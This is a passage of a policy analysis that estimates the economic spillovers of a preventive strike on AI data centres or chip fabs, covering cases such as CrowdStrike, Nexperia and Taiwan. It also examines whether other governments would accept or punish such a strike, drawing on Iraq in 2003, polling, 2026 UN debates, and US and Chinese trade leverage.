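No one has published a reliable total for the losses from the 2026 attacks, but an accident two years earlier gives some idea of the scale. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, of which insurers would cover only 10 to 20 per cent. The estimate leaves out smaller firms and everyone outside the United States, so the total was higher.

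The CrowdStrike failure damaged no hardware, and most of the computers were working again within days. An attack on a big cloud region would probably affect fewer companies but for much longer. A rough way to compare the two is

loss abroad ≈ foreign customers affected × loss per customer per day × days until they find a replacement

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 foreign businesses each lose $200 a day. Their total loss is $40 million if they find another provider in two days and $7.3 billion if they need a year. The number of days also varies most in the real cases. Utels needed two hours, Kazakhstan's taxi users about a day and a half, and some AWS customers several months.

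A few days of app outages would rarely persuade a government to sanction the United States or China. The striker faces more risk when customers cannot replace the chips or services they lost, which is likely after a strike on a chip fab.

### Why chips are harder to replace

Factories in Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019, according to a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group. Logic chips do the calculations in phones, computers and AI systems, and TSMC made most of the advanced ones. Taiwan's share has probably slipped a little because TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, but the company still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that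 AI processors need.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. A company that lost an advanced fab would have to compete for new machines with every other chipmaker that was expanding, which would slow projects in countries that had nothing to do with the strike. Chinese companies would not add to this competition, because Dutch export controls already prevent them from buying the machines.

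Even minor damage to a fab can take months to repair. In March 2021 a fire at a Japanese fab owned by Renesas, a major supplier to carmakers, burned about 5 per cent of one clean-room floor. Suppliers and carmakers sent people to help, but the plant did not regain full capacity until late June. The fire worsened an existing chip shortage. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in revenue that year, though the fire caused only a small part of that loss.

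### Estimates of a disruption in Taiwan

Several groups have estimated what the world would lose if Taiwan stopped supplying chips. Much of the difference between their estimates comes from different assumptions about the disruption.

| Source | What it assumes | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, 2021 | Taiwan's contract chipmakers produce nothing for a year | $490 billion in revenue for makers of electronic devices |
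| Rhodium Group, 2022 | A blockade stops Taiwan's trade, before any sanctions or military response | Well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | A year-long blockade of Taiwan | About 5 per cent of world output in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | A war that draws in the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output, in the first year |

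The $490 billion estimate comes closest to measuring only the loss of chips, but it is out of date because it was made before the AI boom. AI and other high-performance computing now bring in more than half of TSMC's revenue. In 2023, economists at the US International Trade Commission estimated that a major disruption in Taiwan could raise the price American buyers pay for logic chips by as much as 59 per cent.

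The larger estimates are less relevant to a single raid. Bloomberg's war scenario includes blocked shipping lanes, a shock to financial markets and a breakdown in trade between China and the countries that side with Washington. Much of the loss therefore comes from other governments punishing China, and they would bear a good part of it themselves. A government that read these estimates would have a strong reason to choose mild sanctions.

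Taiwan is an odd target for a preventive strike, since it is not racing for AGI. China might attack Taiwan's fabs to deprive American companies of chips. But Chinese companies also buy chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, though not its best AI chips, so China would share the damage. The most likely targets for the United States would be Chinese fabs, such as those of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei and ordinary chips for many other customers.

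### The Nexperia dispute

A dispute in 2025 showed that ordinary chips are worth more to the world than their price suggests. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that often cost a few cents each. A modern car contains hundreds of them. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70 per cent of the chips Nexperia makes in Europe.

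Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada. In November it estimated that the shortage would cost it about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion, in operating profit for the year. That was about half of Nexperia's annual worldwide sales of about $2 billion.

The governments involved concentrated on restoring the supply of chips. China began to allow exemptions after President Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October, and the Dutch government, which had acted first, gave way and suspended its order on 19 November. No government imposed sanctions on China over the export ban, although the ban had hurt companies in Germany, Japan and the United States that had no part in the dispute.

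Nexperia is an imperfect guide because the Dutch order was a legal measure and did less lasting damage than a bomb would. The Chinese plants were intact and could resume exports as soon as Beijing allowed it. If an American strike had destroyed them, Honda would have had to find other suppliers and test their parts, which usually takes months. Its losses would have been much larger, and Japan would have had nobody to negotiate with for quick relief.

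### Helium and other materials

The war with Iran interrupted the supply of at least one material that chipmakers need, helium. Fabs use it to cool silicon wafers during production, and some steps have no good substitute for it. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas and shipped it through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian attacks stopped gas production at Qatar's main complex in early March, and helium production stopped with it. The closure of the strait then blocked the usual export route.

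Helium spot prices rose sharply, but the big chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan said early in the war that they had stocks and other suppliers. They could also outbid most other users, since helium is a very small part of the cost of a chip. Similarly, in 2022 Russia's invasion closed the Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the neon used in chipmaking lasers, but fabs kept running on their stocks while producers elsewhere, many of them in China, increased output.

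Materials that several countries can produce are less of a worry than finished chips or the fabs themselves. A long interruption in supply would be more serious for helium than for neon, because liquid helium slowly boils away and is hard to store for more than about six weeks. The war also threatened fabs' electricity supply, because Taiwan generates almost half its power from imported gas, and about 30 per cent of that gas came from Qatar.

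### Training sites and shared sites

Strikes on different kinds of AI facility would harm third parties to very different degrees.

| Target | Who outside the country loses | Time to find a replacement | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre that only trains AI models | Mainly foreign investors in the developer | Little for outsiders to replace | Yandex's supercomputers |
| Shared cloud data centre | Banks, shops and app users who rely on it | Hours to months, though some data is lost for good | AWS in the Gulf, Yandex in Kazakhstan |
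| Fab making basic chips | Makers of cars, appliances and machinery | Months | Nexperia, the Renesas fire |
| Fab making advanced chips | Most of the electronics industry | Years | Economic models only |

Yandex lost both AI computing and ordinary services. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), a Ukrainian outlet's summary of an investigation by the website T-invariant, all three of the company's supercomputers shut down indefinitely. Ukrainian media have a reason to emphasise the damage, and after the second strike Yandex said that it was still assessing the machines at Sasovo. The supercomputers may have been ruined or only switched off, but people in Kazakhstan complained about taxis rather than the loss of AI computing.

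An attacker trying to spare third parties might struggle to find a site used only for AI training. According to Martin, two of the three Yandex sites did cloud work as well as AI, and the railway website failed after a strike on the site that housed two supercomputers. RUSI's analysts say most governments do not know which data centres their critical services depend on. An attacker is unlikely to know more than Indonesia's government does about which data centres Indonesia's banks rely on, so it could not reliably estimate the harm beforehand.

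Even a site used only for training has some foreign owners. Japan's SoftBank and Gulf investors have put large sums into American AI companies, and pension funds around the world hold shares in those companies' suppliers. If a strike led investors to expect more strikes, the fall in share prices could cost outsiders more than any cloud outage. But shareholders' losses would be spread thinly over many countries, and a government is less likely to act on them than on the closure of a car factory that has run out of chips.

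### Dependence on the striker

Governments may hesitate to punish an attacker they depend on, as European governments did in 2022 because they relied on Russian gas. Russia had supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and more than half of Germany's. In March 2022 a group of economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann estimated that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's output by between 0.5 and 3 per cent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such models, and the chemical company BASF warned of the worst economic crisis since the Second World War. The EU banned Russian coal and then most seaborne oil that year, but it did not ban pipeline gas.

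By September 2022 Russia itself had cut off most of the gas. Gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level, and the German government set aside up to €200 billion to protect households and firms. The German economy still grew slightly in 2022 and shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2023. The economists had been roughly right, but governments had acted on what they feared. An attacking country that supplied something essential could count on the same fear, at least for the first few months.

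Europeans froze Russia's reserves and sent weapons to Ukraine while still paying for Russian gas. Their dependence on that gas affected which penalties they chose and when they imposed them. By 2023 Russia supplied less than a fifth of the EU's gas imports, and a law adopted in January 2026 will end the rest by late 2027. A country that carried out a preventive strike could therefore escape sanctions on its most important exports at first and still lose the customers over the following years.

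The United States has a similar hold over cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent of the European market, and most European companies could not switch providers quickly. A strike could strengthen this hold. When Iran knocked out Amazon's sites in the Gulf, the company helped customers move to its regions in other countries. If the United States bombed Chinese cloud sites, many of their foreign customers would have to turn to American companies, and their governments would then find it harder to punish the United States.

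China's advantage is in materials and basic manufacturing. It processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which are used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. When it restricted exports of some of them in April 2025, several European car suppliers had to stop production lines, and the EU responded mainly by negotiating for licences. If China struck American AI facilities, angry European governments would have to consider the risk of losing those supplies.

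A Chinese attack on Taiwan's fabs would destroy plants that nearly every rich country relies on and leave the remaining advanced fabs mostly in the United States and South Korea. Other governments would then depend on the United States for advanced chips and on China for rare earths. Some would probably try to avoid taking sides, as Kazakhstan has done, but the United States could withhold the scarce chips from countries that don't join its sanctions.

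## Whether other governments would accept that the AI was a threat

Governments that depend on the striker for chips or rare earths may keep quiet whatever they think of a strike. Others are freer to act on their own view of whether the danger was real. The clearest example of how foreign governments receive a striker's evidence is from 2003, when the United States tried to win over such governments before invading Iraq by presenting its evidence to the UN Security Council.

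### The American case against Iraq

In November 2002 the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0 to give Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and UN inspectors returned. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented American intelligence to the Council. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers and showed satellite photographs of what he said were chemical weapons bunkers. Relying on defectors, he described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. He also argued that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium and was sheltering terrorists linked to al-Qaeda.

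Few governments changed their minds after Colin Powell presented the US case on Iraq's weapons to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Ten eastern European countries issued a statement that day calling the US evidence compelling, but NATO had invited seven of them to join the previous November, and they needed the US Senate's consent to do so. France, Russia and China wanted to give the UN weapons inspectors more time. Three days later the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told a conference in Munich, with the US defence secretary in the audience, that he was "not convinced".

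The inspectors then weakened the American case. On 14 February their leader, Hans Blix, told the Council that the activity in one pair of Powell's photographs could have been routine. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA said that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. He had also found no evidence that Iraq intended to use the aluminium tubes for anything but rockets.

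Meanwhile Britain, Spain and the United States had proposed a second resolution, declaring that Iraq had wasted its final opportunity. They needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. Only Bulgaria joined them openly. Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan would not commit despite heavy lobbying, although several relied on American aid or trade. On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said France would vote no whatever the circumstances. The sponsors withdrew the text a week later and blamed the French, but they had never shown they had nine votes.

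Chirac told *Time* in February 2003 that Iraq probably possessed weapons of mass destruction and that the world was right to be disturbed, but he objected to a war while inspections were still making progress. The Americans lost the argument in the Security Council partly to governments that shared much of their fear, more than a year before their own search team concluded that the weapons did not exist.

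### What the Council's approval changes

Many people abroad who opposed the Iraq war would have accepted it if the UN Security Council had approved it. In January 2003 Gallup International asked people in about 40 countries whether they favoured military action against Iraq under no circumstances, only if the UN sanctioned it, or even if America and its allies acted alone. In Britain about 10 per cent accepted a war by America and its allies alone, and another 39 per cent accepted one only with UN approval. The figures were 9 and 39 per cent in Germany, and 7 and 27 per cent in France. Shortly before the invasion, MORI found that about a quarter of Britons would support joining it if inspectors had found no proof of hidden weapons and the Council had not voted for war. About three-quarters would support joining if inspectors had found proof and the Council had voted for war.

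People do not always act on such answers. More than half of Britons backed the Iraq war once their troops were fighting, although the Security Council had never voted for it. Support did not rise in the same way in France or Germany, which had no troops in the invasion, and most third parties to a strike on an AI project would have no troops involved either.

Scholars differ on why Security Council approval matters. Erik Voeten argues in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005) that a Council vote helps other governments act together to restrain a superpower, which none of them can do alone. He thinks law and morality have little to do with it. If the Council approves a use of force, other governments infer that the superpower is staying within limits they can accept. Each government has more reason to expect that others will resist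 if the superpower goes ahead without approval.

Alexander Thompson's *Coercion Through International Organizations* (2006) puts more weight on the information that such an organization's approval conveys. Foreign leaders learn from it that the attacker's aims are limited. Foreign voters, who know less, learn that governments with different interests think the attack will do some good. *Validating Threat*, by Stefano Recchia and Jonathan Chu (2021), adds that approval persuades people that the danger is real.

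In most experiments, approval from an international body raises public support for the use of force. Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda found this among Japanese people asked about American military action. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco et al., 2011) found that approval mattered most to Americans who had little confidence in their president. Foreigners who distrust the leader of the attacking country might respond the same way, although the study did not test them.

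The Security Council would not approve a strike on an American or Chinese data centre, because the United States or China would veto it. Whether another body could take its place depends on why the Council's approval matters. If it matters because it gives governments information, another trusted body could provide some of that information. If Voeten is right, a substitute would be harder to find, since the Council's vote counts only because governments expect one another to treat it as decisive.

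A state that strikes without the UN Security Council's permission may still avoid its condemnation, as NATO did over Kosovo. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 without permission, and two days later the Council rejected, by 12 votes to 3, a Russian resolution demanding an end to the bombing. Most members accepted that the Yugoslav government's treatment of Kosovo's Albanians was an emergency. But they had seen refugees on television for months, and there would be no similar pictures of the danger from an AI training run.

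### Three separate beliefs

To accept a strike, a foreign government would have to believe that advanced AI is dangerous, that the targeted project was dangerous, and that force was the right response. Chirac's position on Iraq shows that a government can agree with much of the attacker's case and still oppose the use of force.

Imagine a government that is 80 per cent sure that advanced AI is dangerous. If it is, the government sees a 20 per cent chance that the bombed project was close to building it. If both are true, it sees a 30 per cent chance that force was the right answer. It would then put the chance that the strike was justified at

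0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05

Certainty that advanced AI is dangerous would raise the result only to 6 per cent, because that belief was already strong. Evidence about the project good enough to move the 20 per cent to 80 would raise the result to 19 per cent. The government would still probably condemn the strike unless it also changed its mind about force. These numbers are made up, but a striker would probably gain little by repeating general warnings about AI to people who already largely accept them.

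### What the public thinks

Most polls are about AI in general. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 adults outside the United States, about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned and 42 per cent felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

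Someone worried about "daily life" may be thinking of jobs or fake videos rather than a superintelligence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used questions closer to what the attacking state would fear. Respondents rated AI from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" to human society, and said whether their country should work with others on global problems even if it lost some sovereignty. But a person could answer "always a risk" without thinking that any existing project was a threat.

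Concern about extinction from AI has been widespread in the United States for some time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent of whom agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed when asked the same question the following year. The question didn't specify a remedy, so those who agreed could have had in mind anything from more research to a treaty.

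People who fear AI do not always want to restrain it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more willing to support military uses of it. The researchers had expected the opposite. People who think the technology is dangerous may want their own side to have it. A Gallup poll described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) found 48 per cent of Americans against developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent in favour, but opinion shifted towards developing them once people heard that another country was doing so. They wanted to match a rival's programme, which is much easier to support than bombing it.

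Many people in developing countries want more AI data centres, the kind of building a strike would destroy. BizPac Review's *Americans really don’t want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026) reports a Public First poll in which 74 per cent of Nigerians and 65 per cent of Indians supported building more, against 26 per cent of Americans and about 30 per cent of British, French and German voters. BizPac Review is a conservative site, and its article concentrated on the American result. Opposition in rich countries is partly about electricity and water, so opponents would not necessarily sympathise with an air raid.

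The only direct test of public opinion on attacking a rival's AI is a small pilot, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, which recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel connected with LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a leading subject. About half of them read a scenario in which China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and China planned to give it control of the Chinese armed forces within weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Only 38 per cent of these readers, or about eight people, authorised it.

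The sample is far too small to tell us about any country, and the participants were playing the American president rather than a foreign government. But they probably worried about superintelligence more than most people do, and most of them said no even though the scenario gave them strong intelligence and unanimous advice. They also put the chance that the United States and China would someday inspect each other's AI laboratories at 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent among those who had not read about the crisis.

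Polls on Iran show a similar reluctance. American leaders have described its nuclear programme as a danger for more than twenty years, but AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone too far* found in 2026 that only about a third of Americans supported airstrikes on Iranian military targets, and that many had no opinion.

### What governments have said

Governments increasingly accept that advanced AI is dangerous. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, members worried about cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and unequal access, but disagreed on whether to govern AI centrally or leave regulation to each country, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

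The warnings were much stronger a year later, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed the Council on 23 September 2026. Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger "humanity as a whole". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent", as quoted in Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The law of self-defence requires a threat to be imminent, but Bengio was describing the technology and did not accuse any country of preparing an attack.

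None of the speakers at the Security Council briefing proposed using force. Amodei asked for common standards for testing models and for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Britain and France wanted international action. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and ways to respond to emergencies. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

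The American position on AI would make a strike on China hard to defend. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that needed careful management (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). If his government then bombed a Chinese data centre as a danger to everyone, other governments would ask why it had refused the rules they had proposed.

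American terminology would also make a warning harder to interpret. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the whole field "super intelligence", or SI. When the United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts otherwise match closely, and both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting incidents. If Washington warned that China was close to "superintelligence", foreign officials might reasonably ask whether it meant a system that could overpower them or an ordinary chatbot.

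The talks have since made some progress. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to guard against misunderstanding (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general statement by Xi that AI should stay under human control.

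Bessent also called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them against computer networks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He recommended that American laboratories defend against this threat by staying ahead.

European officials also take rapid AI progress seriously. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, though officials had once expected this in 2050. But *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that European governments have little ability to follow frontier work and that Europe hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A European government could therefore believe that AGI was near and still be unable to check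 a claim about a laboratory in Hangzhou. To accept the claim, it would have to take the striker's word, which several members of the UN Security Council refused to do over Iraq in 2003.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

Washington would also need to show that China was trying to build the kind of AI it feared. The evidence for that is mixed. CNAS considers four interpretations of Beijing's approach and concludes that a messy combination of all four fits best. AGI is rising among the government's AI priorities, but it is not the guiding aim of China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley. CNAS adds that this could change, but might never do so.

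The finding comes from an American think tank that has no obvious motive to play down Chinese ambitions, since it wants Washington to rehearse intervention. After a strike, Chinese diplomats could quote the finding to undecided governments.

A state can reach AGI without aiming for it, and a project can become dangerous without any change in national policy. China could also hide a serious effort behind modest public statements. The United States would then have to rely on secret intelligence about software, which is harder for outsiders to judge than a reactor. In 2003, Powell could at least show the UN Security Council photographs of buildings that inspectors could visit.

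### A strike as protection of a monopoly

Many governments might conclude that the striker was protecting its lead. That motive would explain much of American behaviour without any reference to safety. Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We're leading now over China by a lot, and everyone else," and promised to keep it that way. He has suggested selling China a better type of Nvidia chip in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a November rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Washington says it wants to stop Chinese firms from renting the chips abroad, but officials in countries such as Indonesia and Brazil may mainly notice the exemption for American companies.

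Beijing has already made arguments it could use to portray a strike as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and has offered developing countries open-source models and shared cloud services. Global Times described the CNAS study's strike option as an extreme form of America's desire for technological hegemony. Executives outside China have raised similar concerns about unequal control of AI. Altman told the Security Council that no single company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else (Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the same meeting that the biggest risk was the unequal distribution of powerful AI, including between a few countries and the rest.

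In the technology press, Collins asked why anyone should trust the United States with AGI if China could not be trusted with it, and whether China would be entitled to bomb American data centres for the same reason. According to the Chinese-language site Huaqiao Wang, the American arms analyst William Hartung said it would be extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centres because of how China might use them in future.

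Foreign publics do not seem ready to give Washington the benefit of the doubt. Pew also asked people in its 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

A state that attacked a rival's AI facilities could sincerely fear for humanity and also want to keep its lead, and outsiders would struggle to separate the motives. Its own conduct would be the best evidence. Few governments would believe that the United States had attacked a Chinese model for safety if it kept training its own largest models. Stopping that training before the attack would remove most of the reason to suspect it of seeking a monopoly. Allies that use American AI might have less reason to object, but Negele and colleagues warn that Europe faces a choice between deep dependence on foreign systems and economic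 marginalisation, so some European leaders might dislike an American monopoly almost as much as a Chinese one.

### Agreements and inspections

The striker could more easily persuade other governments that the AI was a threat, the hardest part of its case, if the target had already accepted a rule against building it. Proposals for an enforceable ban on superintelligence rely on this. The 2018 strikes on Syria are an example. Syria had joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013, and in October 2017 an international team concluded that its government had used the nerve agent sarin that April. After another apparent chemical attack in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired about 100 missiles at a research centre and two storage sites. Most international lawyers thought the strikes were illegal. But when Russia asked the Security Council to condemn them, only China and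 Bolivia joined it in voting in favour. Eight members voted against and four abstained.

The international reaction to the Syrian strikes was mild partly because they responded to the use of a weapon rather than trying to prevent it, Syria had few allies left, and there were apparently no deaths. Still, nobody had to be persuaded that chemical weapons were dangerous or that Syria had promised not to have them. Governments could argue only about whether it had broken the promise and whether missiles were a sensible response.

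Independent findings can help an attacker's case even without proof of a weapon. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel bombed Iran, the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had breached its duties to inspectors. It did not say that Iran was building a bomb. The finding gave European governments something to cite besides Israeli intelligence, and they were gentler with Israel than with Iran that month.

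Inspectors can also undermine a government's case for a strike, as Blix and ElBaradei did over Iraq. A government that expected this might prefer to attack without inspections. But inspectors' support is valuable to a government with good evidence because outsiders know the inspectors could have disagreed.

AI has no equivalent inspectors. Bengio's panel can describe the risks in general but has no power to enter a laboratory. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a smaller step, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry verifiable marks or run on distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. Under such a scheme, a data centre found running unmarked military systems would have broken a known rule, and foreign officials could understand that without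 secret forecasts. The scheme would help less with a civilian project that became dangerous by accident, and countries outside the cartel might see it as another monopoly.

Mueller's chapter in the same volume suggests that a developer could use transparency to reassure rivals who might otherwise attack. Transparency could also help other governments judge whether a project was a threat. If China had let foreign experts examine a project and they had found nothing alarming, an American strike on it would look much worse. If China had refused every request, other governments would be more suspicious, but only slightly, because the United States would be unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors either.

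The incident channel between Washington and Beijing might eventually supply some of this evidence. A government that had used it to report a dangerous system and ask for an explanation, and had received none, could show that it had tried something short of force. But the channel is bilateral, so Brazil and Indonesia would hear about the exchange only from whichever side chose to publish it. The warning would be much easier to believe if a third party were on the line or a neutral body held a shared record. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but neither government has proposed either change.

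## Four scenarios, by who strikes whom

Governments that rejected the striker's evidence would still have to decide whether to punish the striker, and their choice would depend heavily on which country it was. Western countries cut off most of their trade with Russia after it invaded Ukraine, but none imposed sanctions on the United States for invading Iraq. The most likely strikers and targets are the United States and China, and each could make punishment expensive for others, though in different ways.

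### What the two powers could hold over other countries

| Source of leverage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world goods exports, 2025 | 8.3% | 14.4% |
| Share of world goods imports, 2025 | 13.2% | 9.7% |
| Share of the world's currency reserves held in its money, early 2026 | 57.1% | About 2% |
| Allies under defence treaties | 31 other NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and others | North Korea |
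| Veto in the UN Security Council | Yes | Yes |
| Goods that others struggle to replace | AI processors and cloud services | 91% of refined magnet rare earths, and 94% of the permanent magnets made from them |

China accounts for about 12 per cent of world trade in goods (exports plus imports) and the United States for about 11 per cent, according to the World Trade Organization's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026). But other countries depend on China mainly as a supplier and on the United States mainly as a customer. Losing a supplier can stop a factory within weeks, while losing a customer usually does damage more slowly.

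Recent tariffs show how reluctant governments are to retaliate against the United States. Between January 2025 and the end of February 2026, the trade-weighted average American tariff rose by 11 percentage points to 13.5 per cent. Canada's average rose by only 1.8 points and China's by 0.8, partly because Beijing and Washington agreed to lower their tariffs on each other in May 2025. Most other governments negotiated. A bombing would cause more anger than a tariff, but the same governments would still fear losing American customers.

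The dollar gives Washington a second kind of leverage. In December 2023 Washington threatened to cut off foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia, although Beijing had not joined the sanctions. China has no comparable power over foreign banks. Starting a war with Iran has not yet weakened the dollar, whose share of reserves rose from 56.4 to 57.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Econbrowser blog post *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month*. But only one month of the war fell in that quarter, and central banks move their money slowly.

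Because both countries have a veto, neither would face sanctions that bind every UN member. Under a rule adopted in 2022, the General Assembly debates any veto within ten working days, but it cannot impose penalties.

### China's rare-earth controls

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare earth metals and for magnets containing them.

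China's magnet exports halved in April and more than halved again in May, to 1,238 tonnes. That was 74 per cent less than a year earlier and the lowest monthly total since February 2020, according to customs figures reported by GDN Online, a Bahraini news site. Shipments to the United States fell even more sharply, to 46 tonnes in May, about 92 per cent less than in March, according to Adamas Intelligence, a firm that studies the market. Customs officers also held back some magnets that needed no licence, on suspicion that they contained restricted metals.

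Some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or temporarily closed factories, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) commentary *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). Prices in Europe reached up to six times those in China. Trade flows later recovered, but in 2026 the IEA still found prices for two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium, about five times higher in Europe than in China.

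China seems to have gained something from its rare-earth export controls. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* notes that after exports resumed, Trump lifted controls on some Nvidia chips and postponed a large tariff increase. Ursula von der Leyen went to Beijing in July to ask for looser restrictions. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the change to the chip rules, so rare earths may not be the only reason for it.

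Beijing could respond to an American strike almost at once by ending its suspension of export controls it has already drafted. In October 2025 China announced much wider rare earth controls, covering five more metals and, from December, foreign-made products in which certain Chinese materials made up more than 0.1 per cent of the value. It suspended these controls after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and has extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). The licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). China has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but it still prohibits exports to American military users (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on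 export of critical minerals* (2026)).

The IEA estimates that the October controls, fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. The likely loss is far smaller, because that figure counts the value of the cars and electronics that depend on rare earths. Manufacturers would ration what they had, redesign some products and find a few other suppliers. In *Rare earths, hard choices*, Aquiar, Darracq Paries and colleagues (2026) judge that the 2025 controls were too short-lived to have significant macroeconomic effects. A few months of restrictions can badly hurt particular industries without causing a recession.

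Using this leverage may also weaken it. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that China's 2010 restrictions led to a surge of innovation abroad that let manufacturers use rare earths more efficiently. Carmakers can also afford higher prices, because rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of a car's value. But replacing Chinese supply takes a long time. In *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, the IEA expects existing and announced projects to meet less than a fifth of magnet demand outside China by 2035. If a race to AGI ends within a few years, China is therefore likely to keep this leverage throughout.

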